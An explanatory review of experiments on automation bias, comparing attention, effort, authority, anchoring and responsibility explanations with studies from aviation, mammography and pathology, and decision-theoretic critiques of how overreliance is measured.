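# Experiments that test rival explanations of automation bias

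## Automation bias and how experiments measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to errors when the aid gives wrong advice or fails to flag a problem. Psychologists first described it in aviation in the 1990s, and researchers have since documented it in medicine and other work where people make decisions with a computer's recommendations. Researchers still disagree about whether it occurs because people stop paying attention, save effort, defer to the machine as an authority, anchor on its answer (a value they have already seen pulls their own judgement towards it), or shift responsibility to it.

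One well-known result fits all five explanations. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for classifying breast images. The researchers showed them a suggested category for every image, which appeared to come from an AI system but was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

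| Readers | Mean experience with mammography | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

After ten correct suggestions in a row, the readers could have learned that they didn't need to pay close attention. Their reading times fell over the session, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, but practice or a decision to save effort could also have made them faster. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reported that the inexperienced readers gave the system a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and themselves two out of ten for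 skill, which looks like deference. The readers could also have anchored on the suggestion, since they saw it while choosing a category. No patient's care depended on the readings, so they could leave the responsibility to the machine without harming anyone.

The experienced readers' advantage doesn't narrow down the possible explanations. They know more than beginners, but they also trust themselves more and need less effort to read an image, and experimenters can't randomly assign people ten years of practice.

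A second gap in the study, which its authors acknowledge, is that nobody read the mammograms without the AI. We therefore can't tell from the published percentages how much right suggestions helped the inexperienced readers and how much wrong ones hurt them. If these readers would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have rated 75% correctly, nearly all of the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions came from the harm done by wrong ones.

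### The terms

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, in work on automated aids for pilots. The same research programme divided the resulting errors into two kinds, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five of the programme's studies. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error happens when someone acts on wrong advice from the aid even though other available information contradicts it.

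The mammography errors count as commission errors, although a reader with five months' practice may not have been able to see that the image contradicted the automated advice. Skitka's experiments avoid this problem by using gauges that anyone can read.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires. An operator who looks at a gauge once a minute is complacent if the task requires a look every ten seconds, but not if it requires one every five minutes. Whether a person who checks rarely is making a mistake at all is a separate dispute. Complacency can exist without any error, since the system may happen to work even when it is checked too little.

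Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and researchers measure it on trials where they know the advice is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone in a hurry, for example, may accept advice from a system they distrust. Overreliance is a broader term than automation bias because it includes cases where the person had nothing to check the advice against. Verification means checking the advice against other information before acting on it.

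### Four ways to measure it

The simplest design compares people with and without an automated aid on the same events. In the first study that Skitka reports, 80 students worked at a desktop flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

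Neither group received a prompt on those six events, so the difference came from having the aid rather than from the events being hard to spot. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

The students also did not think the monitor was infallible. Skitka had told them that it could fail, and after the task they guessed that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had actually announced 94%. This counts against the simplest version of the deference explanation, in which people defer to a machine because they think it never fails, though the students guessed after they had had a chance to catch some of the monitor's failures.

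Researchers can also make this comparison by testing one group of people twice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the tool failed to mark. The experiment measures omission errors and includes the unaided baseline that the study by Dratsch and colleagues lacks.

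The experiment has its own weakness, because every reader worked unaided first. Among healthy women whom the tool wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool, so the readers did not simply obey the prompts. A general drift towards recalling fewer women in the second round would also produce both changes, even without automation bias. Reversing the order for half the readers would have helped to rule out any drift caused by the repetition itself.

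In a second design, the experimenter plants wrong advice to separate its effect from the difficulty of the case. Real systems tend to fail on hard cases, where people fail too, so the two are hard to tell apart when errors occur naturally. In Skitka's simulator, the monitor gave six false directives that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that those instruments were always accurate, but on average they followed 3.92 of the six directives. There is no comparable figure for students without a monitor, since they had no directives to follow, so Skitka treats the result as a description of how often the error occurs.

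Experiments need enough planted errors to measure their effect, so the advice is wrong more often than it would be in ordinary work. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent experiment that used the same proportion. Six radiologists read 200 examinations both with and without an AI's recommendations, 30% of which the investigators had secretly shifted by one category so that the errors stayed plausible. Such high error rates could bias the results in either direction. Participants who notice the errors may become warier than they would be at work, while those who don't will make many more mistakes than they would with a good system. The percentages therefore measure susceptibility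 under the conditions of the experiment and should not be used as forecasts for a clinic.

Both designs record what people decide, but researchers can also record what people check before deciding, through clicks, opened files or eye movements. Taib and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes and found slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) in cases where the AI had missed a cancer. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. A drop is consistent with inattention, but the fixation rate fell by only about 6% while sensitivity fell by almost half, so the first drop is unlikely to explain all of the second. An average over the whole image could conceal a larger drop at the tumour's location. Even a fixation on the tumour would only show that the reader's eye had rested there. The reader might still have failed to notice the tumour, or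 have seen it and given it too little weight.

### Weight of advice

The fourth design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor design, comes from research on how people take advice from one another. Participants answer a question, see the advice, and answer again. This improves on counting how often people agree with the aid, which, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, doesn't distinguish someone who followed the advice from someone who had reached the same answer alone.

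When the answers are categories, researchers count how often people switch to the advised one. When the answers are numbers, they usually compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An AI says 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, so the pathologist has moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means the person kept their first answer, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. A negative value means they moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they overshot it. If the first answer already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

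*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula to Harvey and Fischer (1997) and cites earlier findings that people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice. Moving about halfway, a weight of about 0.5, would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. By that standard, people use too little advice on average, although the automation bias literature is about people using too much.

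The formula also doesn't include the correct answer. If the correct figure in the example is 60%, the pathologist has halved an error of 20 points. If it is 40%, the pathologist has changed a correct answer to one that is wrong by 10 points. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second is overreliance. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also counted "negative consultations", in which wrong AI advice overturns an initially correct judgement. Their 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's predictions. The rate of negative consultations was about 7%.

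That two-week gap makes any shift between the two answers harder to interpret. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, with or without an AI. If a pathologist's first estimate was too low by chance, the second will tend to be higher, and therefore closer to an accurate AI's figure, even if the pathologist ignores the AI. The usual form of the design, with both answers in one sitting, largely avoids this problem, but having to answer before seeing the advice may change how people treat it.

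The weight of advice also can't be used on its own to determine why someone moved toward the advice. Rosbach and colleagues use reliance on the AI as a proxy for both automation bias and anchoring. That is reasonable for measuring how far pathologists move, but a pathologist who moves half the distance produces the same data whether they deferred to the AI, anchored on its number or wanted to be finished.

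### What makes an experiment discriminating

To choose between explanations, an experimenter has to change one factor while holding the others fixed, and at least two explanations have to predict different results from that change. Skitka's comparison changes one factor and holds the others fixed, but the explanations all predict the same result. An automated monitor gives people a reason to look away, an easier option, a source to defer to and something else to hold responsible, and each of these could lead them to miss more events.

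Greater reliance on an aid under time pressure doesn't show that people are saving effort, because a time limit does more than make checking harder. When Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit on half of their images, pathologists relied more on the AI. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements no more often than it did without the limit, though the resulting errors were larger. A time limit also leaves less attention for the image and less time to adjust away from a number already on the screen, so inattention and anchoring predict the same rise in reliance. It may also make the pathologists' unaided estimates worse, in which case relying more on the AI is sensible. Earlier experiments cited by Rosbach and colleagues disagree even about the direction of the effect, which may well vary by task because time pressure changes so many things at once.

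A better test would show every participant the same wrong number at the same moment, with the same information to check it against, and vary only the source label, which is what the experimenter says about who or what produced the advice. If people defer to machines as authorities, their answers should be closer to the number when it is labeled "AI" than when it is labeled "colleague". If they merely anchor on a value they have seen, the label should make no difference.

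When an experiment compares advice labelled as an AI's with advice labelled as a colleague's, participants may assume that the AI is more accurate. The experimenter therefore has to state the accuracy of both and check that participants took it in. In Skitka's experiment, three of the 40 students who had the monitor said afterwards that it was 100% reliable, although their instructions had said otherwise. A finding of "no difference" between labels favours anchoring only if the experiment had enough participants to detect the difference that deference predicts. A comparison among five very experienced readers, the number in the mammography study, would detect only a large difference.

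## Five explanations and the results each predicts

Three of the five explanations come from Mosier and Skitka, who suggested in 1996 that people misuse automated aids because they avoid mental effort, treat the computer as an authority, or feel less responsible for a task they share with it. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues built a larger model from those ideas in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army. The attention explanation comes from research on operators who monitor automated equipment. The anchoring explanation comes from the psychology of judgement, where it originally had nothing to do with machines.

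Research on attention began with faults that operators missed, while research on anchoring began with numbers that people misjudged. Neither was originally meant to explain both omission and commission errors, so some of their predictions are vague.

### Attention

People can watch only so much at once. When software takes over one of several jobs, they turn to the jobs they still have to do themselves and miss the software's failures. Being busy is enough to cause this, even in people who aren't lazy and don't trust the software very much.

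The best-known evidence comes from a flight simulation in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Participants kept a marker on a target with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant through four half-hour sessions for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 82% of the missed malfunctions when reliability alternated and 33% when it stayed constant. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they caught nearly all the missed malfunctions whether or not reliability varied.

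The single-job result is the best evidence for the attention explanation. Similar software monitored similar gauges, and people missed its failures only when they had other jobs to do. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned people to one job or three within the same experiment.

The gap between 82% and 33% is harder to explain by a shortage of attention, because both groups had the same three jobs. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The software caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving the participant two or seven to catch. Both groups therefore had an average of 4.5 to catch per block. Participants had ten seconds to notice each one, while a green "OK" light above the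 gauges stayed on. Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference.

If people in the constant group had moved their attention from the gauges to the other jobs, they should have done those jobs better than the alternating group did. The researchers found no significant difference, but they could have missed a modest gain. In another experiment in the same report, fuel scores varied so widely between people that an apparent improvement did not reach statistical significance.

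The researchers had expected the gap for a different reason. They borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. When the software shut down altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the alternating group. The attention explanation therefore seems to need a second part, that when competing jobs limit how much people can watch, their opinion of the software helps determine what they stop watching.

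More direct evidence that the jobs compete comes from the other experiment in the 1992 report. People tracked the target better when software handled the gauges or the fuel, and noticed gauge problems faster when software handled one of the other jobs. But Skitka's students tracked their target no better with an automated monitor than without one. If the monitor freed some of their attention, they don't seem to have used it for tracking, and their minds may have wandered.

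In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) extend the attention explanation from missed failures to wrong advice, as part of a model that combines several mechanisms. They point out that experts as well as beginners become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. One would expect both if the cause were limited attention rather than a lack of skill.

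### Effort

Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers" because they tend to take mental shortcuts, or heuristics, instead of working a problem through. An aid's answer is a convenient shortcut. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) includes this idea in its definition of the term, as errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This makes the effort explanation partly true by definition, which is a good reason to define automation bias by what people do and leave the motive open.

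Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) quotes Skitka and her colleagues: "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort."

The advantage of this explanation is that it accounts for people who check some of the time. They check when checking is cheap or when a mistake would be expensive, and otherwise they let the aid decide. If the aid is usually right, this may be perfectly sensible. Dzindolet and colleagues take their version from a theory of motivation by the psychologist James Shepperd, in which people work harder when the outcome is worth more to them:

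outcome value = importance of the outcome − cost of working hard

The effort of checking rises with the number of other tasks, fatigue, boredom and the trouble of switching between automatic and manual control. Importance rises with the rewards for success and the penalties for failure. A technician should therefore check more when watching one screen at the start of a shift than when watching four at the end, even though a missed fault matters equally in both cases. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people in combat, where mistakes can be fatal, may not overrely on aids at all. They cite interviews with Gulf War soldiers who turned their automated systems off, but those soldiers may simply have distrusted the systems.

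"Saving effort" can mean deciding that a check isn't worth the trouble, or taking the shortcut out of habit without deciding anything. Someone who has decided against checking should respond to a bonus straight away, while someone acting out of habit may not respond until something interrupts the habit.

Skitka's simulator is a difficult case for the effort explanation because checking took so little effort. The gauges were on the same screen as the monitor's messages, yet students still followed most of its false directives. The effort explanation would have to mean that they were avoiding the effort of a glance. They could have had a reason to, since the joystick task never stopped and every glance took their eyes off the target. But then they would have been saving attention for another task, which is the attention explanation.

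The students reported trying equally hard with and without the monitor. But Skitka asked whether they had tried to track better and respond faster on every trial, not whether they had tried to check the monitor. A student who cut back only on checking could still have truthfully reported trying equally hard.

### Authority

People may also follow a machine because they think it is more accurate than they are. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, students were about to judge whether each of 200 photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. Some expected to see a computer's answers first, and others a previous participant's. Both groups were told that their aid was imperfect. On average, students predicted that the computer would make 14.19 errors and the person 46.17, equivalent to 93% and 77% accuracy.

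This difference could reflect a reasonable guess about which of the two is better at scanning photographs. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) came closer to isolating the effect of the machine's status by keeping the argument the same whether it came from a person or an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge). The 84 participants considered the expert systems more objective and rational than the human advisers.

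Both results concern what people think of machines, and neither shows that people follow machines more. High expectations may not last. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their monitor's reliability after using it. Dzindolet and colleagues cite older research in which people began with low expectations of automation. In their model, people rely on an aid based on how they think it compares with themselves, so a person who rates a computer at 93% and themselves at 95% has no reason to defer to it.

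Unlike the attention and effort explanations, the authority explanation can account for a person who looks at the evidence, understands that it contradicts the machine, and follows the machine anyway.

This explanation has two versions, which researchers often conflate. People may defer because they believe the machine is more accurate, or they may comply with it much as they would with a person in charge. Aviation Today describes the computer as an authority figure that users also think is smarter than they are. If participants believe that the machine and a human adviser are equally accurate, the first version predicts that they will follow both equally, while the second predicts that they will still follow the machine more.

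### Anchoring

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that a number people have just seen can pull their estimates towards it even when it is irrelevant. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel had stopped at 65.

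People don't consider a wheel of fortune an expert, and they can't blame it for a wrong answer. If a random number can move people's estimates this far, a number from an AI might do so for the same reason, whatever they think of AI. Anchoring is therefore the simplest of the explanations when the advice is a number, because it requires no assumptions about machines.

Anchoring is harder to demonstrate with a real aid, because the aid's numbers contain information. Rosbach and colleagues, who treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias, fitted a statistical model to their pathologists' final estimates. The AI's number carried nearly as much weight as the pathologist's own earlier estimate. They interpret this as anchoring, though sensibly averaging the two estimates would produce the same weights. To show anchoring in the original sense, an experimenter would need to give participants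 a number they know is worthless.

Anchoring also fits omission errors poorly, because a silent monitor gives no value to anchor on. Treating silence, or a green "OK" light, as a suggestion that everything is normal would not explain why one group in the gauge experiment caught far more malfunctions than the other, since both saw the same green light.

### Responsibility

People tend to work less hard on a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did when working alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when detecting brief flashes on a screen, a task similar to monitoring a gauge. The responsibility explanation is that people treat an automated aid as another member of the crew and leave part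 of the job and part of the blame to it.

Believing that the check is somebody else's job can explain why people check less even when they have the time, can see the evidence and don't think much of the machine.

Skitka has some evidence that her students thought this way. Those who agreed that the monitor had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more omission and commission errors. But they answered after the task, and a student who had stopped checking for any reason could truthfully agree. The wording is also ambiguous. Off-loading responsibility for a gauge may mean holding the monitor to blame if something goes wrong, or just leaving the monitor to watch it, which someone might do to save effort.

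People loaf in groups when nobody can tell who contributed what, but a single operator working with a computer can't hide this way, because any mistake is plainly theirs. Dzindolet and colleagues partly concede this weakness in the comparison with groups. Their remaining explanation is that operators feel dispensable and see little point in contributing when they think the aid is better than they are.

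People seem to feel more needed when a task is hard. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Harkins and Richard Petty in which groups of nine loafed when they had to think of uses for a knife, but not when they had to think of uses for a detached doorknob. The responsibility explanation would then predict less reliance on an aid for hard tasks, whereas attention and effort predict more. This prediction is not firm, because a hard task can also make the aid look better by comparison.

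### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the change in omission or commission errors that each explanation predicts for a single manipulation. Dzindolet and colleagues state several of the predictions about workload, costs and penalties, and Skitka states the main contrast in the last row. The other entries are inferences from each explanation's assumptions.

| Change | Attention | Effort | Authority | Anchoring | Responsibility |
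| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More tasks at once | More errors | More errors | No change | No change, or more errors if moving away from the anchor takes thought | No change |
| Cheaper checking | Fewer errors, if checks take less time from other tasks | Fewer errors | No change | Little change | No change |
| Advice labelled as a machine's instead of a person's | No change | No change | More errors | No change | Unclear |
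| Advice shown after the person's own answer instead of before | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | No change | Fewer errors | Little change |
| Having to justify one's performance | No change, unless other tasks suffer | Fewer errors | No change | Little change | Fewer errors |
| Contradicting evidence in plain view | Far fewer errors | Far fewer errors | No change | Slightly fewer errors | Fewer errors, if people had handed over only the watching |

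"No change" means the explanation gives no reason to expect a change. A person who believes in the machine's expertise may still glance at a gauge if doing so takes no time or effort.

The effort explanation predicts that the source label will have no effect, because a shortcut is equally convenient whether a person or a machine provides it. Dzindolet and colleagues also expect people to use advice from humans as a shortcut in the same way as advice from machines.

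Labeling an aid as a person or a machine could affect responsibility in either direction. A colleague can take the blame for a mistake and a computer can't, so people might lean more on the colleague, but they may also feel it is unfair to benefit from someone else's work. Dzindolet and colleagues let participants choose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or their aid's, and asked them to justify the choice. Of those whose aid was a person, 44% said they relied on themselves because they felt morally obliged to, compared with 17% of those whose aid was a machine. People who feel freer to lean on a machine would follow it more than they follow a person, even if they considered the two equally expert, so an effect of the label doesn't prove deference.

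Accountability could also increase errors if people defer to machines. Someone who expects to explain a decision to a supervisor may find it easier to defend following the computer than overruling it. The prediction depends on whether the supervisor will judge how carefully the person checked or only what they decided.

### Evidence in plain view

Suppose a pilot's computer reports a fire in the first engine, while the gauges show that the first engine is normal and the second is failing. The pilot shuts down the first engine. The pilot may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. Skitka calls the first possibility "short-circuited analysis" and the second discounting.

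An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by describing both readings to participants side by side, so that nobody has to search. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose the wrong engine when they must check the gauges themselves. If only five do so when given both readings, most of the original errors came from failing to look, as the attention and effort explanations predict. If 58 still do so, they are seeing the evidence but giving it too little weight, as the authority explanation predicts. A figure in between, such as 30, could mean that both kinds of error occur, or that some people look at the gauge readings without taking them in.

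In Skitka's version of the test, participants also learned how often the computer and the gauges were right. This makes it easy to say which choice is correct, but it changes two things at once, because a person who normally overestimates computers now has an accurate figure to use. If the errors disappear, that person might have failed to look at the gauges in the cockpit, or might have deferred to the computer there because of a mistaken belief that the experimenter has since corrected. Only the second version of the authority explanation, in which people comply with the machine regardless of its accuracy, clearly predicts that errors will continue. A fairer test of the first version would put the gauges in plain view for everyone and give the accuracy figures to only half of the participants.

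Displaying the evidence can't distinguish the attention explanation from the effort explanation, because it saves people the trouble of looking and, if they are reading a scenario on paper, also removes the competing tasks.

### Advice before or after an answer

Varying whether pathologists see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer separates anchoring from deference. Suppose 40% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells and the AI wrongly shows 60%. A pathologist who sees the AI's number first might anchor on it and settle on 50%. If the same pathologist has to answer first, they might say 40%, see the AI's 60% and move only to 43%, because they now start from their own answer. A pathologist who defers to the AI as an expert should end up equally close to 60% in both cases.

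If people do better when they answer first, that would therefore count against authority as the whole explanation, but it would not establish anchoring, because the attention and effort explanations predict the same improvement. Answering first makes people look at the slide, which removes errors of attention. It also means they have already done the work, so copying the AI saves them no effort.

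To separate anchoring from effort and authority, the experimenter could show half of the participants a number and tell them that it came from a wheel. Anchoring predicts that the number will still shift their estimates toward it. Effort predicts no shift, because a number they know is random can't replace the work of counting cells. Authority also predicts no shift.

### The pairs that are hardest to separate

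The attention explanation says busy people are unable to check, while the effort explanation says they are unwilling to. The two are difficult to tell apart because checking takes both attention and effort. Dzindolet and colleagues cite the finding that people caught the software's failures when the gauges were their only job. They take it as evidence that each extra job increases the effort of checking, so people check less. The attention explanation also fits this finding, because people with three jobs may have had no attention left for checking.

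An experimenter could pay participants for every failure they catch without changing their other tasks. Participants with effort to spare should then catch more failures and do the other tasks equally well, while those whose attention was already full could catch more only by doing the other tasks worse. The 1992 results of Parasuraman and colleagues make a strict shortage of attention unlikely in that experiment, because the alternating group caught far more failures than the constant group without measurably worse tracking or fuel management. The results don't show that the constant group chose to save effort, since people whose minds have wandered also have attention to spare.

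Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found automation bias even in people with only one task. That research suggests that the difficulty of checking an aid's output may itself be a cause. But a difficult check takes more concentration and more work, so this finding also fits both explanations.

The responsibility and effort explanations also overlap. Social loafing is a reduction in effort, and people who expect to answer for their mistakes try harder. If accountability leads participants to check more, they may have checked less before because they held the machine responsible for mistakes, or because they were saving effort while little was at stake. Both could be true, because feeling less responsible may be why people make less effort.

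Combining two rows of the table would separate the explanations better than varying accountability alone. When the contradicting evidence is in plain view and easy to understand, trying harder helps little, so the effort explanation predicts that accountability will hardly matter. If people still follow the machine less when they expect to take the blame themselves, the expected blame must affect their choice in some way other than making them search harder.

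## Whether reliance on an aid is an error at all

All five explanations assume that a person who misses an aid's failure has made a mistake. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged this in 2000. An operator with several jobs can't watch everything at once, and an aid that rarely fails rarely needs watching, so the best strategy is to check it from time to time. Some failures will start and end between checks. If each fault stays on the screen for 10 seconds and the other jobs leave time for one check every 20 seconds, the operator will miss about half the faults even while dividing their time perfectly.

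A researcher therefore can't infer complacency from missed failures. They have to work out how often the operator should look, then show that the operator looks less often. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. Their objection applies to the 1993 gauge experiment, in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh inferred complacency mainly from how many malfunctions people caught.

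### When a check is worth making

The same reasoning applies to a single piece of advice. If nobody checks it, the expected loss is the chance that the advice is wrong multiplied by the cost of an error. A check removes the share of that loss that it would catch, but it also costs something. Checking therefore pays when

(1 − reliability) × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

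Suppose an error costs $100, a check costs $3, and a person who checks has a 90% chance of catching the error. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.9 × $100 = $4.50 on average, more than it costs. If the aid is right 98% of the time, a check saves only $1.80 and isn't worth making. The two amounts are equal when the aid is right about 96.7% of the time. A person who stops checking when the aid improves from 95% to 98% is therefore responding correctly, even though they may look lazy.

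Under this rule, whether to check also depends on a person's skill. When the aid is 95% reliable, a beginner who would catch only half of the errors saves 2.5 by checking, so the beginner should accept advice that an expert should check. This could explain part of the gap between beginners and experts in the mammography study.

Checking can also do harm, because people sometimes reject correct advice. If the aid is right 95% of the time, checking leads someone to reject 2% of its correct advice, and each wrong rejection also loses 100, the expected loss from wrong rejections is 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9. This reduces the net saving from 4.5 to 2.6, and the check is no longer worth making.

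Reliance on an aid can still be an error. Skitka's students could check a directive by glancing at instruments they knew were always right, so their chance of catching a false directive was close to 100%. If they thought one directive in 20 might be false, a glance was worthwhile unless the effort was more than a twentieth as bad as following a false directive. Skitka didn't assign a value to either, but a glance is unlikely to have taken that much effort.

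### Whether people fall short of the optimum

Parasuraman and Manzey replied in 2010 that people fall short even of a standard set for the particular task. How far this answers Moray and Inagaki depends on how researchers set the standard. In experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system, for example, the standard is to check every reading needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis. Someone who checks fewer readings has made a mistake only if checking takes little effort compared with the harm from the errors it prevents, which is the point in dispute.

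A better answer would need an optimum that takes the other jobs into account. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had repeated the gauge experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker, and in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* they calculated such an optimum for it. They had operators look at one job at fixed intervals, in time with a metronome, and measured how much performance suffered as the looks became less frequent. They then searched for the division of attention with the smallest total loss across the three jobs, assuming one look per second. The best strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the tracking target every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

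People whose software was constantly and highly reliable did fall short of this standard. They looked at the gauges less often than the other groups and missed more malfunctions. But by the eighth of 12 ten-minute blocks, they were looking about as efficiently as the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency, which should grow as people get used to a reliable system. The group's detection rate stayed low even after its members began looking more often, so infrequent looking can't easily explain the later misses.

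The calculation also makes a questionable assumption about how much each missed malfunction matters. Because the researchers had told participants that the three jobs were equally important, the model gives the same total penalty for missing all the malfunctions in a block, whether there are two, as with the highly reliable software, or seven, as with the less reliable software. Each miss therefore counts three and a half times as much with the more reliable software, which is why the optimal rate of looking is almost the same for both. If every miss carried the same penalty, people with the more reliable software should look less often, and the group that seemed complacent would have been closer to the optimum.

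Parasuraman and Manzey's reply therefore only partly succeeds. People can fall short of a standard that allows for competing jobs, but the size of the shortfall here depends on a value the researchers chose. Some groups with less reliable software also divided their attention suboptimally, mostly by watching the fuel too much and the target too little, so dividing attention poorly doesn't always mean trusting the aid too much.

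### Counting only the wrong advice

Overreliance measures what people do when advice is wrong, so it is a poor measure of whether their overall policy is sensible. For example, we can compare two people over 1,000 cases, with the aid that is right 98% of the time and the same costs as before.

| | Never checks | Always checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 out of 20 | 2 out of 20 |
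| Cost of errors | 2,000 | 200 |
| Cost of checks | 0 | 3,000 |
| Total cost | 2,000 | 3,200 |

An experimenter who scored only the 20 cases with wrong advice would record 100% overreliance for the person with the better policy. The score would leave out the other 980 cases, where that person skipped a check and lost nothing. Researchers still need trials with wrong advice to find out why people accept it. But to judge whether people rely on an aid too much, they have to score all the trials, decide how bad an error is compared with the effort of a check, and know how well people would do alone. They also have to judge participants by what those participants could have known about the aid's reliability. The readers in the mammography study, for example, had no way of knowing that the suggestions would get worse after the first ten.

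Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe a contradiction that arises when researchers score reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. People with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They seem to rely on the AI too little, since they would have scored higher by always following it. Yet when researchers look in the same data for the most serious mistakes, they find that people accepted wrong advice, and conclude that people rely on the AI too much.

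Guo and colleagues instead measure how often a person follows the AI across all cases where its answer differs from the person's own. They compare this rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how accurate each tends to be on similar cases, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. Under their definition, a person over-relies only if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

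Suppose a person and an AI disagree on yes-or-no questions about 100 images, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right about 40 of the 50 sharp images but only 10 of the 50 blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp images and the person on blurred ones, and gets 80 right. Always or never following the AI gets 50 right, so good judgement can add at most 30. Even the ideal decision-maker accepts wrong advice ten times, because nothing distinguishes those ten sharp images from the other 40.

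Someone who follows the AI on half of the sharp images and half of the blurred ones follows it as often as they should, but chooses the cases badly and gets only 50 right. Guo and colleagues call the resulting shortfall discrimination loss. Someone who follows the AI on three-quarters of each kind also gets 50 right on average. The best possible score for a person who follows it that often is 65, so half of their 30-point shortfall comes from following too often (reliance loss) and half from choosing the wrong cases. The two people are equally accurate, but a general warning to trust the AI less would help only the second.

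When Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, they found sources of loss in each that the original interpretations had not accounted for. But the method doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki. The ideal decision-maker studies every image without spending any time or effort, and knows how often the AI is right about blurred ones even if nobody told the participants. A person who does worse than this ideal may lack that information, or may have sensibly decided that a closer look wasn't worth the time.

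### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

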